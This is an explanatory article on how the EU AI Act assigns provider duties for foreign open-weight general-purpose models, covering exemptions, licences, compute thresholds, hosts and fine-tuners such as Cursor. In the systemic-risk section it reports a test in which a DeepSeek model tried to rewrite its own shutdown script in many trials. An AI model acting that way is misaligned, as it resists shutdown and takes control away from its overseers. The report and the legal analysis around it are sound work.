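# Who counts as the provider of a foreign open-weight AI model under EU law

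## What a provider owes, and when open weights are exempt

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Those rules bind one party, the "provider". When a company keeps its model on its own servers and sells access, that company is clearly the provider. The provider is harder to identify when a model is open-weight. A developer in China or the United States trains a model and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the finished model, for anyone to download. A site such as Hugging Face hosts the files, a firm in Lyon runs a copy for its customers, and a start-up in Munich fine-tunes another, training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular job. The developer may have no office in the EU and no contract with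 any of these people.

A foreign developer that releases its model for free can still owe duties under the AI Act. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with this year's amendments. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it.

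Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which were published in July 2025 and reportedly formally adopted that November. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission enforces the Act and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who reads the Act differently should expect to have to defend that reading.

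### Which models count

The Act loosely defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a practical test, the European Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. Models below the 10^23 threshold still count if they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

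Because the test measures compute rather than size, a smaller model can pass when a larger one fails. In the Commission's examples, an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) falls short at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters passes at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. The open-weight models that compete with the leading closed ones easily exceed the threshold.

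### The duties

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, lists four basic duties. Article 54 adds a fifth for providers established outside the EU. Providers of open-source models are exempt from three of the five, unless the model is one "with systemic risk", a class that roughly covers the most capable models of the day.

| Duty | Ordinary provider | Provider with the open-source exemption | Provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed |
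|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build the model into their own systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU (non-EU providers only) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, security | No | No | Yes |

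The most demanding requirement is the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give firms that build on the model separate documentation on what the model can do and how to integrate it, without waiting for them to ask.

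The copyright policy must include a way to find and respect opt-outs, the notices by which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a foreign developer needs this policy if its model reaches the EU market, even if it copied the works for training in Hangzhou or Texas, where EU copyright law does not apply.

The authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU whom the provider appoints in writing before placing the model on the market, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office can then raise any compliance matter with the representative. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why, according to the later paragraphs in *Article 54 authorised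 representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*.

The exemption removes the documentation duties because publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

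This reasoning is more convincing as a case for keeping the remaining duties than for waiving the others. Someone who holds the weights can inspect the architecture and run any test, but cannot recover how the developer trained the model or what its internal evaluations found, which the waived documentation would have covered. The exemption must therefore rest partly on the Commission's other argument, that open models help research and economic growth. Waiving the representative also creates a practical problem, because an exempt Chinese developer still owes a copyright policy, a training summary and cooperation with the Commission, but the AI Office may have nobody in the EU to write to.

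The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The conditions for the exemption

"Open source" in the Act is narrower than "anyone can download it". In the European Commission's reading, a provider qualifies only if every item on this list holds:

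- Anyone interested can obtain the model free of charge. The developer may verify users for safety or security reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.
- Anyone can use it. The licence may require credit, or require people who pass the model on to keep the same terms, and it may contain proportionate safety restrictions.
- Anyone can modify it without paying or asking.
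- Anyone can redistribute it, changed or unchanged, on limited conditions such as keeping the copyright notice.
- The developer has published the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The usage information must at least cover inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means for building the model into a system.
- The developer does not charge, directly or indirectly, for any of this.
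- The model is not one with systemic risk.

The ban on charging covers more than a direct price for the model. A developer also breaks it by offering the model free for academic use but charging for commercial use, by requiring users to buy a support contract to get access, or by making the model available only through its own website with advertisements on it. Requiring personal data for access also counts as charging, unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. A developer whose download form feeds a marketing database would therefore lose the exemption.

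Selling a product or service alongside a free model does not disqualify the model from the exemption, as long as nobody has to buy it to use the weights. DeepSeek, for example, offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, mostly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Three kinds of licence

The MIT licence meets the exemption's licensing condition. It lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also meets the condition. It adds a patent grant and a requirement to mark changed files, but contains none of the terms the Commission lists as disqualifying. The exemption has other conditions besides the licence. For example, a developer that publishes MIT-licensed weights without describing the model's limitations has not met the condition on usage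 information.

Meta's Llama models do not qualify for the open-source exemption. Their community licence is free for almost everyone, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. The European Commission's list of terms that disqualify a licence includes requiring extra licensing once monthly active users exceed a certain number. The Commission does not name Meta, but it probably had Llama in mind. The restriction disqualifies the licence even though only a handful of firms are that big, because the rights have to be open to anyone. If any of those rights is missing, the licence is not open source for the Act's purposes.

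The licence for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is reportedly the MIT text with one added requirement that businesses above a certain size display the model's name in their products. It is unclear whether this is a restriction based on user scale, like Llama's, or a credit requirement, which the Commission allows.

The Commission's guidelines can be read as either disqualifying or permitting the Kimi clause. They disqualify licences with "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" and mention extra licensing only as an example, so the clause could fall into that category. But they also expressly permit restrictions that ensure attribution, and a large company that shows the credit needs no permission from Moonshot and pays it nothing. Permitting the clause seems the better reading, because a licence could demand the same credit from every user and still qualify,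 and it would be strange if demanding it from fewer users made the licence less open. Still, a label on a product's screen is a bigger imposition than a copyright notice in a file, and the guidelines do not say how prominent a credit may be. Moonshot would therefore be taking a small risk if it relied on the exemption without asking the AI Office.

A licence that excludes the EU altogether is a different matter, because it can shift the role of provider to someone else.

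### Models with systemic risk

The open-weight exemption does not cover providers of models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is legally presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models.

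According to Recital 104, the exemption is withdrawn because openness is not a sufficient ground for escaping the obligations. The reasoning seems to be that a transparent model can still be dangerous. Publishing weights lets outsiders study a model, but it also lets them run it without any filters the developer has put around its own service. ChinaTechNews reported that in a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without provider-side guardrails, and in 12% with them. The test result covers one behaviour in one model, but people who download weights get the version without the guardrails.

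The provider of such a model owes everything in the table's last column. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties last for the model's life. Some of them fit open weights badly. For example, the European Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, but reporting such a theft makes little sense once the provider has published them. The security duty applies in the ordinary way before release.

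The provider's first duty, under the European Commission's *Article 52*, is to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Since developers budget their computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins. A foreign developer may therefore have to notify the Commission months before the model is available to download.

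### Estimating the compute

For a language model in which every parameter takes part in every step, the European Commission suggests a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change.

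Many large Chinese open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the network's many blocks run for any given token. The Commission gives no separate formula for these models, but its general method is to count the operations that training actually performs, so the natural choice for P is the number of active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much hangs on this. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek gave the model's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its main training run as 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes

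6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Someone who put in the total parameter count would get 6.0 × 10^25, six times over the threshold, and would be wrong. Headlines about trillion-parameter models are therefore no guide to which side of the line a model is on.

V3 is two years old, and a successor could cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold without being enormous. Doubling both V3's active parameters and its training tokens gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With 36 trillion training tokens, the most in any of the Commission's worked examples, a model reaches the threshold at about 46 billion active parameters. A 2026 flagship with figures close to those is a borderline case, and one well above them on both counts is over the threshold. The hardware needed is also within reach. If Nvidia H100 chips run at half of peak performance, as the Commission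 assumes, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

An outsider's estimate of this kind is also likely to be too low, because the count is cumulative. It includes the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, even the samples the developer threw away. The developer's later work on the same base model also counts, since the European Commission treats everything downstream of one large training run as a single model. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it after several updates.

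The compute total excludes some large items, namely evaluations, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic data. The most important omission is probably the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where one model is trained on the outputs of another. A developer can therefore pass on much of what a high-compute model has learned to one trained with less compute. The second model may fall well below 10^25 FLOP yet perform much better than would be expected from its training compute.

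Providers need only estimate training compute to within 30%, so a developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be just over the threshold.

### Arguing a model out, and designating one in

Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. The provider bears the burden of proof and must send its arguments with the notification. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used, with benchmark results as evidence. Safety measures don't help, because the European Commission considers a dangerous model to have systemic risk even if it is well guarded. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

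What counts as "most advanced" changes as the field progresses, so a model that was among the best in 2025 may be ordinary by the end of 2026. That ought to favour open-weight developers who trail the frontier, but this defence weakens as they catch up. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, described Chinese models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 as rapidly closing the gap.

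The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the model's reach among business users. The Commission can therefore designate a distilled or unusually efficient model that the compute threshold misses. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider crossed the threshold without telling the Commission, the Commission can still designate its model, but the duties then apply from the moment of crossing, and the Commission can fine the provider.

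The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. For a European firm choosing a model to build on, that list is a better guide than an estimate of the model's training compute.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed and simplified large parts of the Act in July 2026, but it did not change the definition of a provider, Articles 51 to 55, or the annexes that go with them. It did remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity by a formal act. Providers can voluntarily follow these codes to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

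One change, to Article 25(4), does affect open-weight developers. The article requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices, and their third-party component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the providers need. The new wording explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. So once the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, even a developer that releases a general-purpose model under the MIT licence could need a written agreement with a European company that downloaded the weights without contacting it. It is unclear whether posting a file online makes someone a "supplier" in this sense, and hard to see how the agreement would come about in practice.

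## Who put the model on the EU market: developer, host or integrator

Who counts as the provider depends on who developed the model, whose name is on it, and what first made it available in the EU. For most foreign open-weight models, the same company developed the model, put its name on it and first made it available. For example, a lab in Hangzhou might train a model, release it under its own name and upload the weights to Hugging Face, where anyone in Europe can download them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, first uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU places it on the market, and the developer who uploads it is the provider even if someone else runs the repository.

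Many of the models Europeans can download arrive this way. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of the site's downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). The figure is global and counts downloads rather than users, so it is only a rough guide to what European firms run.

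### Developer, name and first release

If a company pays a contractor to build a model and then releases the model, the company is the provider, not the contractor. When a consortium releases a model, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission accepts that it might be the consortium itself.

Uploading weights is one of several ways to place a model on the market. The Commission also lists offering it through an API (which lets other people's software send requests to the model) or a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's machines, and building it into a chatbot or phone app. Purely internal use can also count, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. In every example except internal use, the Commission specifies that the model is becoming available "for the first time".

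The date of that first release determines whether a model gets the later deadline of August 2027. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In August 2025 it released V3.1, which it made by training the same base model further. Since the Commission would count the two as one model, V3.1 seems to get the later deadline too. This is an inference from the guidelines, and it would favour developers who keep updating an old base model.

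### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is not the provider of models that other people upload, because it did not develop them or have them developed. The law firm Freshfields also reads the guidelines to mean that the developer is the provider when someone else hosts the repository.

The company sees itself in much the same way. In comments on EU platform rules, Hugging Face (2023) described itself as a platform hosting models and datasets. Its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) assigns the training summary and the copyright policy to developers, including those outside the EU, and describes Hugging Face's role as supplying tools that help them comply, such as standard description pages for models.

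Hugging Face is, however, the provider of models it trains itself. SmolLM3, which it released in July 2025, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. By the Commission's approximation, its training took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the threshold for a general-purpose model.

### Strangers who copy or compress the weights

Many Hugging Face users re-upload other people's models, often after quantising them, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Someone who only copies a model is not its provider, because they neither developed it nor had it developed.

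Re-uploading a copy of a model's weights is probably not a new placing on the market. The Commission's AI examples are based on when the *model* first became available, which would make little sense if every copy counted separately. General product law could support the opposite view, because the Commission's *Blue Guide*, its handbook on EU product rules, treats each individual item as placed on the market separately, even if it is mass-produced, and each copy of the weights might count as an item. Even then, the person who re-uploaded the weights would not be the model's developer.

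Quantising a model probably doesn't change who counts as its provider. If the provider quantises its own model, the Commission treats it as the same model. If someone else does, the main test is how much computing power the modification used, and ordinary quantisation uses very little.

Going by the Act's text, renaming a general-purpose model doesn't make someone its provider either. Under Article 25, anyone who puts their own name on someone else's high-risk AI system becomes its provider, but the Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models.

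The guidelines don't settle who the provider is when a developer releases a model only on a Chinese site aimed at Chinese users and a stranger copies it to Hugging Face. The closest rule covers finished products. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and someone else sells a product containing it in the EU, the developer becomes the model's provider there, unless it has ruled that out. Extending this rule to bare weights would make the developer responsible for someone else's upload. That fits the Commission's general approach, but no example in the guidelines applies the rule to bare weights.

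### Cloud firms

If a firm in Frankfurt runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and sells access, the model's provider is still DeepSeek, not the firm, even if DeepSeek earns nothing from the service. Offering a model through an API can place it on the market, but DeepSeek had already placed this one on the market by publishing the weights, and the Frankfurt firm did not develop it.

It is less clear whether the firm provides an AI *system*, which can bring separate duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two terms ambiguous. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including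 an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, an API service looks like a system. But the Commission lists APIs among the ways of placing a *model* on the market, so it apparently thinks a firm can offer a model alone through an API. If the firm adds a chat window, it is offering a system on either view.

### Hobbyists and non-profits

Supplying a model counts as making it available on the EU market only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The activity can be commercial even if the model is free, as when a company publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service. The *Blue Guide* considers how regularly someone supplies a product, the type of product and the supplier's intentions, and it generally excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities.

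Few hobbyists will need this defence for a model they trained from scratch. Reaching 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 H100 chip-hours, or about $110,000 at $2 an hour. Hobbyists on Hugging Face are more likely to compress or fine-tune someone else's model.

Non-profit labs are a harder case. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, regularly releases large open models called OLMo. When the European Commission set the 10^23 threshold, it dropped several smaller models from its reference examples because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. It called them unrepresentative of models that should be in scope. This suggests some leniency, but the Commission's explanation is in a footnote about choosing the threshold and does not create an exemption. The Allen Institute also looks less like an occasional supplier because it releases models year after year. The Act's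 exception for research models does not help, because it ends when the model goes on the market.

### No importer and no distributor

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, EU product law usually places duties on whoever imports the goods. The AI Act does the same for AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, in a copy from May 2026, defines an importer as someone in the EU who places on the market an AI system bearing the name or trademark of someone outside the EU. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available in the EU. According to Freshfields, lawmakers gave importers duties so that systems from foreign developers would also meet the Act's requirements.

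The definitions of "importer" and "distributor" don't mention models. The definitions of "provider", "authorised representative" and "placing on the market" in the same article name general-purpose models alongside systems, so a court could not easily read models into the other two. A Dutch company that keeps copies of a Chinese model's weights for its customers is therefore neither the importer nor the distributor of that model. It does not have to check whether the developer has a copyright policy, or tell anyone if there isn't one.

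Developers with the open-source exemption need no authorised representative either, so there may be nobody in the EU with legal duties for their models. To fix this, lawmakers would have to add the word "model" to the definitions of importer and distributor and also write duties that suit someone who passes on weights, because the Act's specific duties for importers and distributors concern high-risk systems.

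### Companies that build the model into a product

A company that builds a model into its product is normally the provider of the product, not of the model. If a Chinese lab releases weights in the EU and a start-up in Munich puts them into a legal research tool, the lab is responsible for the model and the start-up for the tool.

The lab can avoid being the provider by excluding the EU. For a model first supplied outside the EU, the Commission requires the lab to have ruled out distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including integration into systems meant for that market. Anyone who then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. So does a company that puts such a system into service there, which under the Act includes building one for its own use. A bank in Milan that built the model into an internal tool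 could therefore become its provider.

The bank would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen and draw up technical documentation for a training run it had no part in. It could not use the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes the EU does not give everyone the right to use the model. It would probably also breach the licence.

It would have a decent defence, though, because like the copyist, it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, which is why it made the rule. That is a sensible aim, but the Court of Justice might decide that guidelines cannot extend the definition that far.

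### Llama 4 and Hunyuan

The guidelines do not specify how a developer must announce an exclusion, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* points out. A licence term is the obvious way, and both Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have used one.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a policy that withholds the licence for multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both models in the release, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. The restriction does not apply to end users of a product that contains the models.

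That exception probably defeats the exclusion. A company based in Texas can build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in Lyon without breaking Meta's terms. The terms exclude European licensees but not products that other licensees sell in Europe, and the Commission asks for an exclusion that covers those products. Meta would therefore be the provider of the model inside the Texan app. Meta would have a better argument that it is not the provider if a French company built Llama 4 into an app anyway, because Meta had plainly refused that company a licence. Even then, the Commission could reply that its test concerns the market as a whole, not individual customers.

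Tencent's terms are much stricter. The licence it attached to Hunyuan-A13B in June 2025, like those for several of its other models, applies worldwide except in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent forbids anyone, including end users, to use, copy, modify or distribute the model or its outputs outside the licensed territory. Selling a product in the EU that contains the model would break these terms, so the wording seems clear enough to meet the Commission's test.

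The exclusion is open to challenge because Tencent also put the files on Hugging Face, where people in the EU could download them. The Commission could treat this as a first upload for download in the EU, in which case Tencent itself placed the model on the market and the exclusion comes too late to prevent that. Tencent's best answer is in the *Blue Guide*, under which an online offer must target buyers in the EU, and a website being accessible there is not enough. Tencent's licence refuses permission to people in the EU, which is good evidence that it was not targeting them. The exclusion therefore probably works, though blocking downloads from EU addresses would make it safer.

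If someone re-uploads such a model against the licence and nobody builds it into a product, the model seems to have no provider under the rule as written. For example, a user in Warsaw might repost the Hunyuan weights under a new name. Tencent has excluded the EU, the user did not develop the model, and there is no integrator to take over as provider. The Commission could try to treat the re-uploader as the provider, as it does with integrators, but it has not written such a rule, and a private individual could also argue that the upload was not a commercial activity.

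Once a company builds that copy into a product for the EU, the company counts as the model's provider, though it may not know this. If the re-uploader left out the licence, the download page would not show that Tencent had excluded the EU. A business using a model from an unfamiliar account should find the original release and read its terms.

### What hosts owe under other law

Hugging Face's main duties regarding illegal uploads come from the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. A host is not liable for illegal material its users store unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. EU law bars authorities from making it monitor everything. It must give people a way to report illegal content and, if it removes something, explain its decision to the uploader. Larger platforms must also handle complaints about removals fairly and suspend users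 who frequently post manifestly illegal content, according to Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA*. An uploader can take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions are not binding.

Hugging Face's own rules go further in some respects. Before uploading material, users must minimise the risk that it could help generate child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist content, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The company can remove uploads at its discretion.

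A system of reporting and removal is hard to apply to models. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that AI systems can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. A moderator can judge a reported photograph by looking at it, but can tell little from a file of weights until someone runs it, and the same model may have thousands of lawful uses. Gorwa and Veale, writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, also suggested that hosts might be "distributors". The final definition of that term does not cover bare weights, but it could cover complete AI systems on the same site.

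Hugging Face hosts many of those. Its "Spaces" are small apps that let visitors use a model in a web browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026) reported that 73% of the requests monitored in its investigation of Spaces were sexual, and that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of moderation. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that seven of the nine most-used image-editing tools produced a fake nude in response to a simple request. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the Commission and two French authorities. The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to both the DSA and the AI Act, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

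Hugging Face had faced similar criticism before. Its head of communications told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, including content users reported, and asked people to report any they found.

Spaces raise a different AI Act question from weights, namely who provides the AI system that contains the model. This year's EU amendments prohibit providers from offering AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images if that is their purpose, or if it is a foreseeable result and reasonable safeguards are missing. The person who built a Space is the natural candidate for provider of that system, even if a foreign lab provides the model inside. Hugging Face is harder to classify, because it supplies the website and often the computers but did not build the app.

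For ordinary model files, the DSA does not require Hugging Face to check that a developer has met its AI Act duties before hosting the weights. If DeepSeek uploads a model without a training summary, DeepSeek is the one in breach.

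## When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Changing a model can make someone a provider, but copying, hosting or running it does not. A fine-tuned general-purpose model can count as a new model under the AI Act, but the Act does not specify how large the change must be before the person who made it counts as a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider and not acting for it) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The original developer remains the provider of the original model.

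### The one-third test

Those words are hard to apply to a particular model, so the Commission again offers a compute threshold. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original, or equivalently, more than a quarter of the compute used for the original and the modification combined.

The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model enough that authorities, and firms building on it, will need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of new data, which the copyright policy and training summary are meant to cover. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission doubts that its provider could have foreseen how such a large change would affect that risk.

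The threshold is a fraction because the same fine-tuning costs more on a bigger model. A given dataset takes ten times as much compute on a model ten times the size. A fixed threshold would catch people who modify large models and miss those who make the same change to small ones. With a fraction, the parameter count P in the Commission's approximation cancels out:

(6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D

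Here D is the number of tokens in the original training and d is the number in the modification. For ordinary training, the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. If the original developer used 36 trillion tokens, the modifier would need to use more than 12 trillion to meet it.

Most fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Suppose a firm in Munich takes a model with 32 billion active parameters and trains it further on 1 billion tokens of legal text. That takes

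6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about 110 hours of work for one H100 chip. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the firm has added less than 0.01%. To reach a third, it would need about 5.2 trillion tokens and, at $2 per chip-hour, about $1.1 million. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

### When the original compute is unknown

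If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that amount.

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows or can estimate its compute | Threshold if not |
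|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Systemic risk, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The test is usually stricter for a modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original model took. A model normally counts as general-purpose because it took more than 10^23 FLOP, so a third of its real compute is more than the fallback threshold, which is a third of 10^23. The same applies to models presumed to have systemic risk because they took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the first row of the table, the fallback lowers the threshold thirtyfold, and the cost of reaching it falls from about $1.1 million to $37,000. The fallback can be more lenient only for the unusual model that got its status another way, such as one that took only 6 × 10^24 FLOP but that the Commission designated as having systemic risk.

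Under the guidelines, the fixed figures apply only when the original compute is unknown, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* correctly states. Some summaries give these figures as the general rule, which would turn many more fine-tuners into providers. People who modify open-weight models should seldom need the fixed figures, because they can read the parameter count from the files and, if the developer has published the number of training tokens, calculate the original compute by multiplication.

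### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, has released two models that seem to pass the one-third test easily. It launched the first, Composer 2, in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this became known only after Moonshot employees examined Composer 2.

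Cursor trained Composer 2 in two stages, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The first was continued pretraining, more of the kind of training that had produced Kimi, but mostly on code. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks and Cursor adjusted the weights to favour whatever had worked. According to The Decoder, Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and that Cursor did the rest. If that means a quarter of the total compute, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, which is above the one-third threshold for becoming a provider.

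Composer 2.5 is further over the threshold. Cursor built it on the same Kimi checkpoint and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reported Cursor saying that 85% of the compute went into its own additional training, about 5.7 times the remaining 15%. A chart from Cursor splits that 15% evenly between Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor K2, according to besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*.

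These are Cursor's own figures, and after the criticism over Composer 2 it had a reason to stress its own contribution. But the benchmark results also point to a significant change in capabilities. On its in-house coding benchmark, Cursor scored Kimi K2.5 at 36.0 and Composer 2 at 61.3. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, was much smaller, and almost zero when measured against the score Moonshot reported for Kimi.

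The Commission is not known to have ruled on either model. Under the Commission's criterion, Cursor looks like the provider of both, assuming it sells to customers in the EU. Cursor could dispute that conclusion in a few ways.

Cursor could dispute which compute counts. If the original model has no systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Continued pretraining clearly qualifies. Reinforcement learning is less clear, because much of the work is generating attempted solutions, and the weights change only when the developer trains on the results. Cursor could argue that generating the attempts contributes only indirectly. But that argument would be unlikely to keep its models under the threshold, because Composer 2 is over it if more than a ninth of Cursor's compute counts, and Composer 2.5 if more than a seventeenth does.

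A better argument is that a coding model isn't general-purpose. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the model "won't help you do your taxes" and wouldn't be able to write poems. The Commission exempts models that are only good for narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, but software engineering is much broader than either. Cursor describes a model that also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web, and the Commission counts code as text. The exemption depends on what the model can do, whatever the company sells it for. It would be surprising if a model that began as Kimi had lost all competence outside programming, but someone would have to test it to be sure. If Sanger is right, Cursor has changed the model's generality so much that the result falls outside these rules.

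It also matters who did the modifying. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the original provider may keep the weights and run the training, and the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whose modification it is. The modification of Kimi for Composer 2 was Cursor's, because Moonshot controlled neither the training nor the servers used for it. The technical report shows that Cursor updated the full set of weights on its own training system, then sent the changes to another company, Fireworks, whose servers generated the model's attempts at the tasks. Moonshot's statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), sounds a little like the API arrangement because it describes Cursor accessing Kimi through a platform hosted by Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership.

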